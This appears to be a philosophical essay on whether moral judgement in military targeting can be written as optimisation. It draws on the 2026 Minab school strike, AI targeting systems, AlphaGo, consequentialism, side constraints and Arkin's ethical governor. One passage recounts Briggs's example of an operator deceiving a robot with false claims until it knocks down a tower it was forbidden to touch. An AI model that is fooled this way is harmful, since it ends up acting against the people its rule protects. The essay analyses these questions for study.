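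The duty of *precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians as far as possible, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Part of this is ordinary optimisation. If three missiles would each destroy the launcher, software can work out which would probably kill the fewest people in the house. Deciding what is feasible is harder. Another 20 minutes of watching might reveal children in the yard, or it might give the launcher time to fire. Somebody has to judge how much danger the attackers, or the people they are defending, should accept to be more certain.

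Then one of the men walks away from the lorry with his hands up. Attackers may not shoot someone who is surrendering. One proposed legal test has three parts: whether he has done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight, whether the attackers could reasonably be expected to notice it in the circumstances, and whether he has submitted unconditionally. The first and third parts are factual, but they concern his intentions, which the crew must infer from a small figure on a screen. The second is partly a value judgment, because it depends on how much care it is reasonable to expect from the attackers.

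The factual questions have clear standards, at least in principle, so people can measure how well a system answers them. For example, the US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan strikes. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures, but they are too old to show how accurate the current software is. To calculate a similar percentage for judgements about what is excessive, people would first have to agree on the correct answers.

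### Turning perception into moral facts

Machine ethics has mostly studied what a system should do once it knows the morally relevant facts, such as that a soldier is surrendering. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot with an ethical reasoner that gives the right answer to any well-formed moral problem. The robot would still have to turn its sensor data into the facts the reasoner needs, and if it got those facts wrong, it would act wrongly.

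To show how wide the gap is, Briggs imagines a robot with only one ethical rule, which is not to knock down a tower of drinks cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, so when the operator orders the robot to destroy it, the robot refuses. The operator then orders it to stand in front of the red tower and drive straight ahead, and it knocks the cans over because it hasn't been told that this would happen. The designers correct this. The operator next claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot accepts this. After another repair, the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away, and this works too. Finally, the designers make the robot distrust anyone who gives it an unethical order, but it then stops listening to honest users who have forgotten which tower is which.

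A chess program avoids all this because the position it receives already contains everything relevant to the game. But the same difficulties arise in practical problems as well as moral ones, as they would for a warehouse robot ordered not to break any eggs. Briggs describes them as the general, long-standing problems of AI, which could in principle be solved.

Moral judgement does enter at one point, in the choice of what to look for. Software that sorts objects into launchers, tanks and lorries will not register the washing on the line unless someone has realised it is a sign of a family. Even a perfect classifier would sort things only into the categories people had given it or trained it to find.

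### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images later showed a playground and sports markings, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the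 site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Briggs's gap therefore exists for people as well as robots. A military lawyer working from that database entry could have applied distinction and proportionality perfectly and still approved the strike, because she would have seen no mention of children.

But the failure also involved a value judgment. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the warnings appeared in the software they used to develop targets. Precaution requires weighing delay against greater certainty, and on this account officials put speed first.

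Sources disagree about what part AI played. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the analysts behind the target list, which the US had probably built up over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Officials on the preliminary inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But the later Bloomberg report, as Chennamkulath summarises it, lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and compressed timelines.

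Reports also differ on how the military used AI in the war as a whole. According to the Oman Observer, Anthropic's language model Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder goes further, reporting that the military used AI to pick thousands of targets.

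Both explanations of the strike could be right. People let the database go out of date, and software that turns days of planning into minutes may have left them less time to notice. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. These errors also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

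The public evidence does not show how much the software contributed at Minab. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. None of these accounts describes a weapon that selected the school by itself, so the case is better evidence about targeting from bad records than about autonomous weapons.

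### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play. Fan Hui, a professional player and one of the judges, said afterwards that humans never play this move because "it's just bad". AlphaGo won the game, and commentators later treated move 37 as the crucial move.

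In *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects software that advises commanders to show it too. For example, the software might recommend sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry. It may have calculated that very few enemy foot soldiers are nearby and that a tank could dislodge the enemy before they finish digging in. But the commander may see only the recommendation, and she knows that tanks are vulnerable in towns.

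According to Simpson, nobody can know in advance whether such a plan is really better than what a human would have chosen. The commander will have trained with the software and seen how often it was right, which helps. But armies don't train against their actual enemy, and the enemy adapts once the fighting starts. Simpson does not conclude that she should ignore the software. If a military knows that its recommendations achieve the objective better, with less risk to soldiers and civilians, he thinks that commanders have a duty to follow them, even when nobody can explain them. (He is mainly interested in who would then answer for the result.)

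The comparison with Go also fails when we judge the decision by its result. If the tank takes the town, that is some evidence that the plan was tactically good. But if the plan also involved shelling a block of flats, taking the town would not show that the attackers were entitled to kill the people inside. No such question comes up about move 37, because a move in Go only has to help win the game.

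Even in Go, a single win is weak evidence that a surprising move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. AlphaGo also baffled the commentators with some moves in the fourth game, which it lost, and those moves were bad. But Go players can test a move by replaying from the same position as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun a battle with a different plan.

The objective also matters more in war. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would have chosen a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. Simpson notes that this design choice was not especially important in Go but that a similar choice is likely to matter a great deal in real life. A system designed only to maximise the chance of taking a town would choose a plan that killed 300 civilians over one that killed three if it raised that chance by one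 percentage point.

Move 37 needed no justification because Go has clear standards. When standards are fuzzy, people have to rely on justifications, and they can't justify an attack that nobody understands. Simpson offers a partial substitute, requiring that autonomous weapons put non-combatants at less risk than a military without them would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. Investigators could check this against a record of civilian deaths, if someone kept one. The record would show how often a weapon killed the wrong people, but not how many deaths would be excessive for the sake of a town.

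### Games with bluffing and negotiation

Chess and Go make the contrast look sharper than it is, because they are unusually tidy games. Simpson mentions Libratus, a program that routinely beats people at poker without seeing their cards, partly by making bets that good players generally consider poor. OpenAI Five beat professional teams at Dota 2, a video game in which each team can see only part of what the other is doing. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego, in which players can't tell which enemy piece is which. That year Meta's Cicero also did well against human players at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and may break their word.

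These systems make several of the differences look like differences of degree. An attacker knows less about the position than a poker player does, but both must act on partial information. Games don't always have a fixed list of moves either, since Diplomacy players can say anything they like to one another. Militaries can also partly make up for the lack of a record by building one in simulators. In a series of simulated dogfights, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. It preferred to fly straight at its opponent and shoot head-on, a manoeuvre so dangerous that human pilots are not allowed to use it in training. Simpson cautions that performance in a simulator may not predict performance in real air combat, but better simulators could narrow that gap.

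Even after this reply, games still differ from the decision to shoot in having an agreed winning condition. Diplomacy players may lie about everything else, but they all accept the same rule for who wins. The drone crew at the farmhouse has no such rule. Faster computers and more data would improve its forecast of how many people the blast would kill, but would not settle how many is too many. However, much of life outside games also lacks a winning condition, so this difference does not set moral choices apart from practical ones. Moor's own examples of fuzzy standards include choosing a career, which need not be a moral decision. Similarly, a government that has not decided what would count as victory over Iran lacks a winning condition for strategic reasons as well as moral ones.

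A difference in consent also remains, and it has more to do with morality. A Diplomacy player whose ally betrays her has no real complaint, because she agreed to play a game that allows betrayal. Simpson uses consent to separate medicine from war. A patient may refuse an AI-recommended treatment because nobody can explain the recommendation, even if refusing worsens her chance of recovery. Soldiers in a professional army gave up that choice when they enlisted, and in return their superiors must not expose them to risks that the campaign doesn't require. The family in the farmhouse has not agreed to anything, and better software could not change that.

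A designer could still try to make the software take the family's position into account by adding a penalty or a ban, the same two changes that could make the missile program hold its fire. The penalty and the ban would sometimes lead to different decisions, because a large enough military advantage could outweigh the penalty but not the ban.

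## Can moral demands be written as a quantity to maximise?

A consequentialist would normally prefer the penalty to the ban. Consequentialists believe that "the overall goodness of results is the most basic moral consideration" (*Consequentialism*, International Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2020). For actions, this usually means that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, rates consequences by how much happiness and suffering they contain. If consequentialists are right, deciding whether to fire on the lorry has the same structure as choosing a draughts move. In both cases the right choice is the one with the highest-scoring outcome, and only the objective function differs.

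In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, published on Daily Nous, the philosopher Douglas Portmore finds something compelling in the idea that a moral theory should first tell people how to rank the worlds they could bring about, then direct them to the act that would bring about the highest-ranked one. Samuel's program follows the same two steps with board positions.

But a consequentialist need not think that good people calculate. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats consequentialism as a criterion for which acts are right, not as a procedure for deciding what to do. Trying to maximise the good may be a poor way to maximise it. A consequentialist general who thinks that frightened soldiers calculate badly could order them never to shoot a man with his hands up, whatever they think it would achieve. The soldiers would not be optimising when they followed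 the order, although the general was when he wrote it. A machine that calculates well, though, would need only the right objective function to find the right act.

### Limits that benefits do not outweigh

The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that rights work as *side constraints*, which are limits on what people may do that they may not trade off against the benefits of breaking them.

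A consequentialist can try to accommodate rights by counting every violation as a bad outcome. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it misunderstood rights. In Brown's example, someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. You should kill the one if the aim is to have as few violations as possible, but if the right not to be killed is a side constraint, you may not, even though more people will die.

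The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) points out that Nozick did argue for these rights, though critics often complain that he just assumed them. He addressed the argument that, just as people accept a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse toothache later, some people should bear burdens so that others can gain more. Nozick answered that the dental patient who suffers is also the one who benefits, whereas no "social entity" suffers and benefits when one person is sacrificed for another. He wrote that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others".

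The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* raises two objections to Nozick's argument. A utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a social entity to hold that it is rational to keep burdens down, whoever bears them, and that the visit to the dentist is just the case in which one person bears them all. Also, if gains to others cannot justify a sacrifice, it does not by itself follow that imposing the sacrifice wrongs the victim. Nozick needed that further claim and did not argue for it separately.

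Nozick's argument still shows that a utilitarian has to accept that a large enough gain to strangers can make it right to kill someone who gains nothing. His constraints bear on whether the drone crew may fire a missile that will kill the family in the farmhouse. They would not settle which of two missiles an air-defence battery should stop, because they limit what people do to others and do not require them to help.

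### Three options and one weight

Suppose the crew has three options. It can fire a large missile, fire a smaller one that may only damage the launcher, or hold fire. Planners have estimated the military value of each option and the number of civilians it would kill on average:

| Option | Military value | Expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: large missile | 10 | 3 |
| B: small missile | 6 | 0.5 |
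| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

To turn the two columns into one quantity, a designer can score each option as

value − w × harm

where w is the amount of military value that the designer would give up to avoid one expected death. The best option then depends on w:

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of holding fire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 0 | A |
| 5 | −5 | 3.5 | 0 | B |
| 20 | −50 | −4 | 0 | Hold fire |

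As w rises, the choice changes from A to B at w = 1.6, where both score 5.2, and from B to holding fire at w = 12, where both score 0. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one value of w to another.

Alternatively, the designer can cap expected harm at 1 and have the software choose the most valuable option within that limit. It then rejects A and picks B. Any weight between 1.6 and 12 gives the same answer, so the cap may look like another way of writing a weight.

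A weight can't always replace the cap, as changing one number shows. Suppose the launcher is about to fire on a town, which raises the value of A from 10 to 100. Under the cap, the software still chooses B. With a weight of w = 5 instead, A scores 85 and B scores 3.5, so it chooses A. Raising w above 33.3 pushes A's score below zero, but B's score is then below zero too, and the software holds fire. No weight makes it choose B. This doesn't settle whether B is the right choice, and some people would think it monstrous to respect the cap and let the town burn.

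The cap is not quite a side constraint either, because it permits B, which may carry an even chance of killing someone. A prohibition on any risk to civilians would be a cap of 0, and the crew would have to hold fire. The law of proportionality matches neither cap, because the harm it allows depends on the military advantage.

The table also has no column for how the deaths would come about. Suppose the launcher stands beside the farmhouse and the blast would kill three people inside. In another version, the crew aims at the house itself, because the launcher's gunner will give up if his family dies. Both attacks could have a value of 10 and an expected harm of 3, so they would get the same score under any weight and the same result under any cap. But the legal rule of proportionality might allow the first attack, while the rule of distinction forbids the second however much it would achieve.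 Many philosophers similarly distinguish harm that is a side effect from harm that is a means to the attacker's end.

A designer could add a column recording whether the attack uses civilian deaths as a means. But she would have to know that this matters, and somebody would have to fill it in based on the purpose of the attack, which the drone's camera does not capture.

### Turning a prohibition into a ranking

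Some philosophers think maximisation can reproduce any sensible moral view if the quantity maximised includes enough factors. They call this *consequentialising* a theory. James Dreier's recipe, which Brown quotes, is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and count them among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. This requires defining an outcome broadly, as everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including the act itself.

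That is not yet enough for side constraints, because two killings are still worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains the usual solution using an example about promises. Most people think that Abe should not break his promise, even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander would have to rank two broken promises as worse than one. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the consequentialiser gives him his own ranking, in which breaking his promise is worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs. If Abe maximises on that ranking, he keeps his promise.

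A programmer could do the same for a drone by making it count only the people it kills itself. She would then have to decide who "itself" is. Imagine that one drone could stop another from the same army from killing two civilians by mistake, but only by killing one. If the drone counts only its own killings, it holds fire. If it counts all of the army's killings, it shoots. (A strict defender of constraints would say that the army may not kill the one even to reduce its own total, in which case the programmer needs a more elaborate ranking.)

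*Going Algorithmic* quotes Portmore's version of the claim, which is that every remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts about which acts are right. Dreier goes further and holds that the two are one theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. If Dreier is right, obeying a prohibition and maximising a quantity differ only in notation.

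This would not show that morality is really optimisation, because utilitarianism can likewise be rewritten as a Kantian theory. On one reading, Kant held that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises happiness, we get utilitarianism, but nobody would conclude that utilitarians were Kantians all along.

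The recipe also helps a machine less than it seems to. In its most general form, it ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives, so whoever builds the ranking must already know which acts are permissible. A machine with the finished ranking could find the right act by maximising, but the moral question would already have been answered.

### Brown's limits

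Brown argues that some moral theories resist the treatment altogether. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, from worse to better, and that an act is right if and only if no alternative would bring about a better world. He then proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Which worlds it is right to choose must not depend on who is choosing. Side constraints fail here. Compare a world in which only I violate a right with one in which only you do. I ought to choose the second world and you ought to choose the first.
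- *No moral dilemmas.* At least one option must always be right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can fail, because someone may be unable to avoid breaking one of them.
- *Dominance.* If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second must never be right in any situation where the first is also available.

Dominance is the least obvious condition. Brown illustrates it with a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. Given options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. If the third option is worth 60 instead, the threshold drops to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the one worth 100 is still available, so no fixed ranking can produce both results.

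The first condition has drawn the most resistance, since Portmore and others allow each person a separate ranking. Brown replies that these rankings amount to "many things that ought to be maximized, a different one for each of us", rather than a single good. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* defends the view that agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints if it assesses outcomes in the first person, as "I kill someone" rather than "Abe kills someone".

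This dispute matters less for the comparison with games than for the definition of consequentialism. When two copies of Samuel's program play each other, each maximises its own result, and the two aims are directly opposed. Games normally give each player a different aim, so this cannot be what makes moral constraints special.

Moral dilemmas are harder to write as a quantity to maximise. Suppose an officer believes that she must never kill civilians and must never abandon a village she has sworn to protect, and the only way to protect the village is to fire on the farmhouse. She would then believe that both options are wrong. A program that picks the highest-ranked option from a finite list always has one (or a tie), so it can never classify every option as wrong. Dreier replies that any theory that produces such dilemmas is implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, as in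 rock, paper, scissors, where every option has another above it, but Brown does not count a circle as a ranking of better and worse.

Brown thinks these results are good news for consequentialists, because a view that could agree with everybody would be empty. The results limit only what can be done by maximising a single ranking. A few lines of code could still apply the 80% rule, or report that every option breaks a prohibition. If moral deliberation has one of these structures, it isn't optimisation in the strict sense, but a machine could still carry it out.

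### Whether the same verdicts mean the same reasons

Maximising a quantity might give all the same verdicts as a moral theory and still leave out why an act is wrong. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made an early version of this objection. They thought that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. On this view, the consequentialiser gets the explanation backwards by saying that breaking the promise is wrong because it is bad.

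Christopher Howard supports the point with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A consequentialised theory can forbid this killing by ranking it as worse than the mafia killing five. But Howard thinks this makes your reason a self-indulgent wish not to be a killer yourself. He thinks the real reason is the sixth stranger, whose value rules out using her as a tool.

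The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialising replies, on Portmore's side, that the ranking can reflect the reason. Because you owe the stranger respect, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use her. That outcome therefore ranks higher for you, which makes killing her wrong. This answers the charge that the consequentialiser is selfish, but it also concedes that the explanation does not start with the ranking. Someone who knew only that one outcome ranked above the other would know what to do, but not that the reason had anything to do with the stranger.

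A program normally receives a score without the reason for it, as the missile program did with the value of the flats. A designer may score "this drone kills a civilian" at −1,000 because of the respect owed to a civilian, but the program receives only the number.

### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

Dreier's recipe handles an absolute prohibition by giving the forbidden act "lexically prior" weight. The term refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. If avoiding civilian deaths has strict priority over military value, the crew compares its options by the risk to civilians and considers military value only to break ties.

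This conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. One of these axioms is *continuity*. Suppose she prefers x to y and y to z. Continuity requires that there is some probability p, greater than 0 and less than 1, at which she is indifferent between

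- getting y for certain, and
- a gamble that gives x with probability p and z with probability 1 − p.

Let x be destroying the launcher without killing a civilian, y be holding fire, and z be killing a civilian. Firing yields x with probability p and z otherwise. Under strict priority, an officer holds fire whether p is 0.99 or 0.999999, because firing carries some risk to civilians and holding fire carries none. She prefers to fire only when p reaches 1 and the risk disappears. No value of p makes her indifferent, so continuity fails, and no set of ordinary numbers can reproduce her choices.

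A very large penalty does not avoid this problem. If x has a utility of 1, y of 0 and z of minus one million, the officer should fire whenever the chance of killing a civilian is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it.

An absolute ban can be written as an infinite penalty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes this approach for a ban on lying, where each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But then any option with any chance of the forbidden act has an expected utility of minus infinity. If targeting software applied such a penalty to killing civilians, a shot with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one would score the same as a shot almost certain to, and the software would have no basis for choosing the safer shot.

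A program can follow a strict priority by storing two numbers for each option and comparing them in order, but it can't combine the two into one utility and maximise the average. So if morality contains strict priorities, its demands can't all be written as a single quantity. One reason to doubt that it does is that driving to buy milk carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and a strict priority on avoiding that risk would forbid the trip. A defender of absolute prohibitions can reply that they cover only intentional killing, and that the risk of accidents can be weighed against benefits in the ordinary way. This reply again depends on the distinction between means and side effects.

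### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a system that combines prohibitions with optimisation. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that people generally credit it as the first working example of explicit ethical reasoning by a machine. It ran in simulation, on a drone whose main software tried to attack every enemy it identified. The ethical governor sat between that software and the weapons and worked as follows:

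1. The main software proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It retrieves the constraints in force. These include the laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
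5. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one rule requires the use of force, the governor blocks the attack.
6. It searches through the weapons and release positions for a combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage, and rules out any that would break a prohibition. If the damage is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.
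7. It lets the attack go ahead or suppresses it. If it suppresses the attack, it reports which constraint was responsible.

In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were legitimate targets inside the kill zone, but a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack at step 4. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy itself, so the governor searched for a release position. It rejected one from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

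No military gain could have justified hitting the hospital, so the rule about hospitals works like a side constraint. The governor did weigh harm to the people in the taxi against the military importance of the target, using a table with five levels. It allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The cap on harm rises with the value of the target, so it is a trade-off made in large steps. The researchers made up the levels for the demonstration, so the table does not establish how much harm is excessive.

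Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* praises Arkin's design because it holds fire by default, so a drone does nothing when it is uncertain. It argues that, unless a human had overridden it, such a drone would not have attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces bombed in 2015. It also concedes that another military could make firing the default.

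The claim about Kunduz depends on step 2. The governor will block the attack if someone has loaded the hospital's coordinates, or if the drone recognises the red cross or the organisation's markings. A governor using the outdated database entry for the Minab school could have allowed that strike. Arkin's team assumed that a drone would eventually be able to tell targets apart accurately, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the tests supplied this information in advance. Critics also doubt that any list of rules could cover every situation on a battlefield. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design.

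### Illegal moves and forbidden shots

Hard limits do not by themselves separate the weapon from the game program, so they are not enough to show that the governor reasons morally. The governor rules out some options entirely, but game programs do too. A chess program never moves a bishop like a knight, however much that would help, and AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before it searches. Dennett remarked that cheating is unthinkable for Deep Blue. If anything, a chess program's limits are more absolute than the governor's, since a human can override the governor.

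The limits may still differ in kind. The philosopher John Searle distinguished *constitutive rules*, which create an activity, from *regulative rules*, which limit an activity that would exist without them. The rules for how pieces move are constitutive of chess, so someone who slides a bishop along a file has stopped playing chess rather than made a wicked but effective move. The rule against shooting people who surrender is regulative. A soldier who breaks it has still shot someone and may gain an advantage by doing so, which is why people need the rule and why it can be hard to keep.

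The distinction between constitutive rules, which define an activity, and rules that forbid actions within it does not exactly match the distinction between games and morality. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, describe games as the pursuit of goals under limitations. They include both rules that define terms, such as what counts as a goal in football, and rules that forbid actions, such as handling the ball. A footballer who handles the ball is still playing football and may well go unpunished. The laws of war also include something like constitutive rules, such as those that define who counts as a combatant.

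Some limits in games exist for moral reasons. Badea and Artus describe the flying wedge, a formation in American football in which the whole team linked arms and charged in a V in front of the ball carrier. It was legal and very effective, but the game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull to watch. A robot footballer would probably store this ban in the same list as the offside rule, even though only the ban protects players from injury.

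Arkin's governor does something similar with the laws of war. A soldier can take a forbidden shot even though he must not, but the governor blocks the drone's forbidden shots before they reach the weapons, so they are no more available to it than illegal moves are to a chess program. The rule is regulative for the people who wrote it and the people it protects, but inside the machine it works much as the rules of chess do. So although Searle's distinction marks a real difference between killing a man who has surrendered and moving a bishop illegally, it doesn't show that the two programs reason differently when they rule these acts out.

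### Several objectives at once

Researchers in machine ethics have mostly given up on maximising a single quantity, often for practical reasons. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher called ethical reasoning "inherently multi-objective". They accepted that one could describe its purpose, very abstractly, as maximising human well-being, but they did not think a function could easily capture well-being. The systems they surveyed broke well-being down into separate features and then had to choose between them.

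These systems chose between actions in different ways. Winfield's rescue robots combined their danger ratings in a weighted sum. GenEth, a program for analysing dilemmas in healthcare, scored two actions on each feature, then chose between them by applying a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts to the differences in score. It could, for example, let a small loss of patient safety outweigh a larger loss of privacy. Ethan, a system that handled emergencies in unmanned aircraft, labelled each flight plan with the principles the plan would violate, such as "do not collide with people", and ranked the plans by how serious the violations were. The researchers proved mathematically that Ethan would choose a plan that broke a principle only if every other plan was worse.

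Ethan thus treats what Brown calls a dilemma as a search for the least bad option. If a pilot's aircraft is failing and she can only choose whom to hit, an absolutist would say she does wrong either way. Ethan cannot represent that judgement, though it is hard to see how accepting it would change what the pilot could do.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use tests that a plan either passes or fails, rather than weights. They write a machine's plans in the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A" and use formal logic to derive, from each ethical principle, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical. The machine can learn from data whether the statement is true, but it does not learn the principles that way, because how people behave cannot establish how they ought to behave. One of the principles is about maximising utility, but a plan that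 scores well on utility must still pass the other tests.

More recently, Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, proposed a general framework for AI systems that advise people and act for them. They count games, along with mathematics and code that software can test, among the tasks where a single clear objective works well. Elsewhere, they think, a system has to work out which objectives apply before it optimises anything. They write its choice as

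a\*(c) ∈ G(A(c), L, C(c), S(c), U(c), Π)

Here c is the context and a\* is the action chosen. A is the set of available actions, L the score of each action on each objective, C the constraints that apply, S the people whose interests count, U the uncertainty and Π the procedure for resolving conflicts. G is the rule that combines all of these. Maximising a single score is a special case of G. A includes asking a question, refusing, and passing the decision to a human, none of which the missile program could do.

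Zhou and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of scores can't capture every constraint. Suppose each of two actions, a and b, has the same scores on every objective in two situations, but a is right in one and b in the other because a constraint applies in only one of them. A weighted sum of these scores must rank a and b the same way both times, so it gets at least one situation wrong, whatever the weights.

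The two attacks on the farmhouse fit this description. The large missile has a value of 10 and an expected harm of 3 whether the family is beside the target or is the target. If w is 1, the score favours firing it in both cases, but distinction forbids firing it when the family is the target.

The weighted sum fails because it lacks a piece of information. A single score may work again once the designer adds a variable for whatever triggers the constraint, so Zhou and colleagues do not claim to have proved that moral demands cannot be expressed numerically. They think the hard part is deciding which features of a situation the system has to represent and which constraints those features activate. For example, the rule against attacking civilians can block the missile aimed at the gunner's family only if someone has thought to include the purpose their deaths would serve.

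## Can moral judgement be reduced to a procedure?

A designer who left out the purpose of the deaths can add it once somebody points out the gap. Someone else may then describe an attack for which the longer list still gives the wrong answer. *Codifiability* is the claim that the list could be finished, so that a finite set of rules would capture correct moral judgement and anyone could apply them without further judgement. Many moral philosophers reject this claim, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, built an objection to autonomous weapons on it:

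1. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
2. Machines can only follow codified rules.
3. Therefore, machines cannot make moral judgements.

They wanted an objection that better engineering could never answer. Complaints about poor sensors hold only until somebody builds better ones, and they count against driverless cars as much as against weapons. If the two premises are true, they are true of every future machine. (The weapons they had in mind go well beyond Phalanx, but would still be narrow systems that could not play chess.)

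### Where the premises come from

The first premise comes mainly from the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". McDowell followed Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argued that people who applied a moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would sooner or later reach a verdict that seemed wrong to them.

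Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint have orders to fire on any car that speeds towards them and ignores two warnings. The rule is sensible, because suicide bombers drive like that. A car ignores both warnings, but its horn is blaring and a woman holding a bleeding child is leaning out of the back window. A decent soldier sees that she is trying to reach the hospital behind him and holds his fire, although the rule requires him to shoot. His commander could add an exception for cars carrying the wounded, but bombers would soon hear about it and bandage a passenger. He could then tell the soldiers to check whether the wound is real if they have time, but they would have to judge whether they do. Each change may improve the rule, but McDowell argues that no number of changes would produce a code that soldiers could apply mechanically.

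Jonathan Dancy went further with *particularism*, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another or count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if he stole it from a library. A particularist would reject even a weighted sum of moral features, because a feature with a fixed weight always counts in the same direction.

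One can accept the first premise without being a particularist. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that any set of rules of conduct would need exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks an act is right only if the best set of rules would allow it, says that working out whether a rule applies can take "sensitivity, imagination, interpretation, and judgment".

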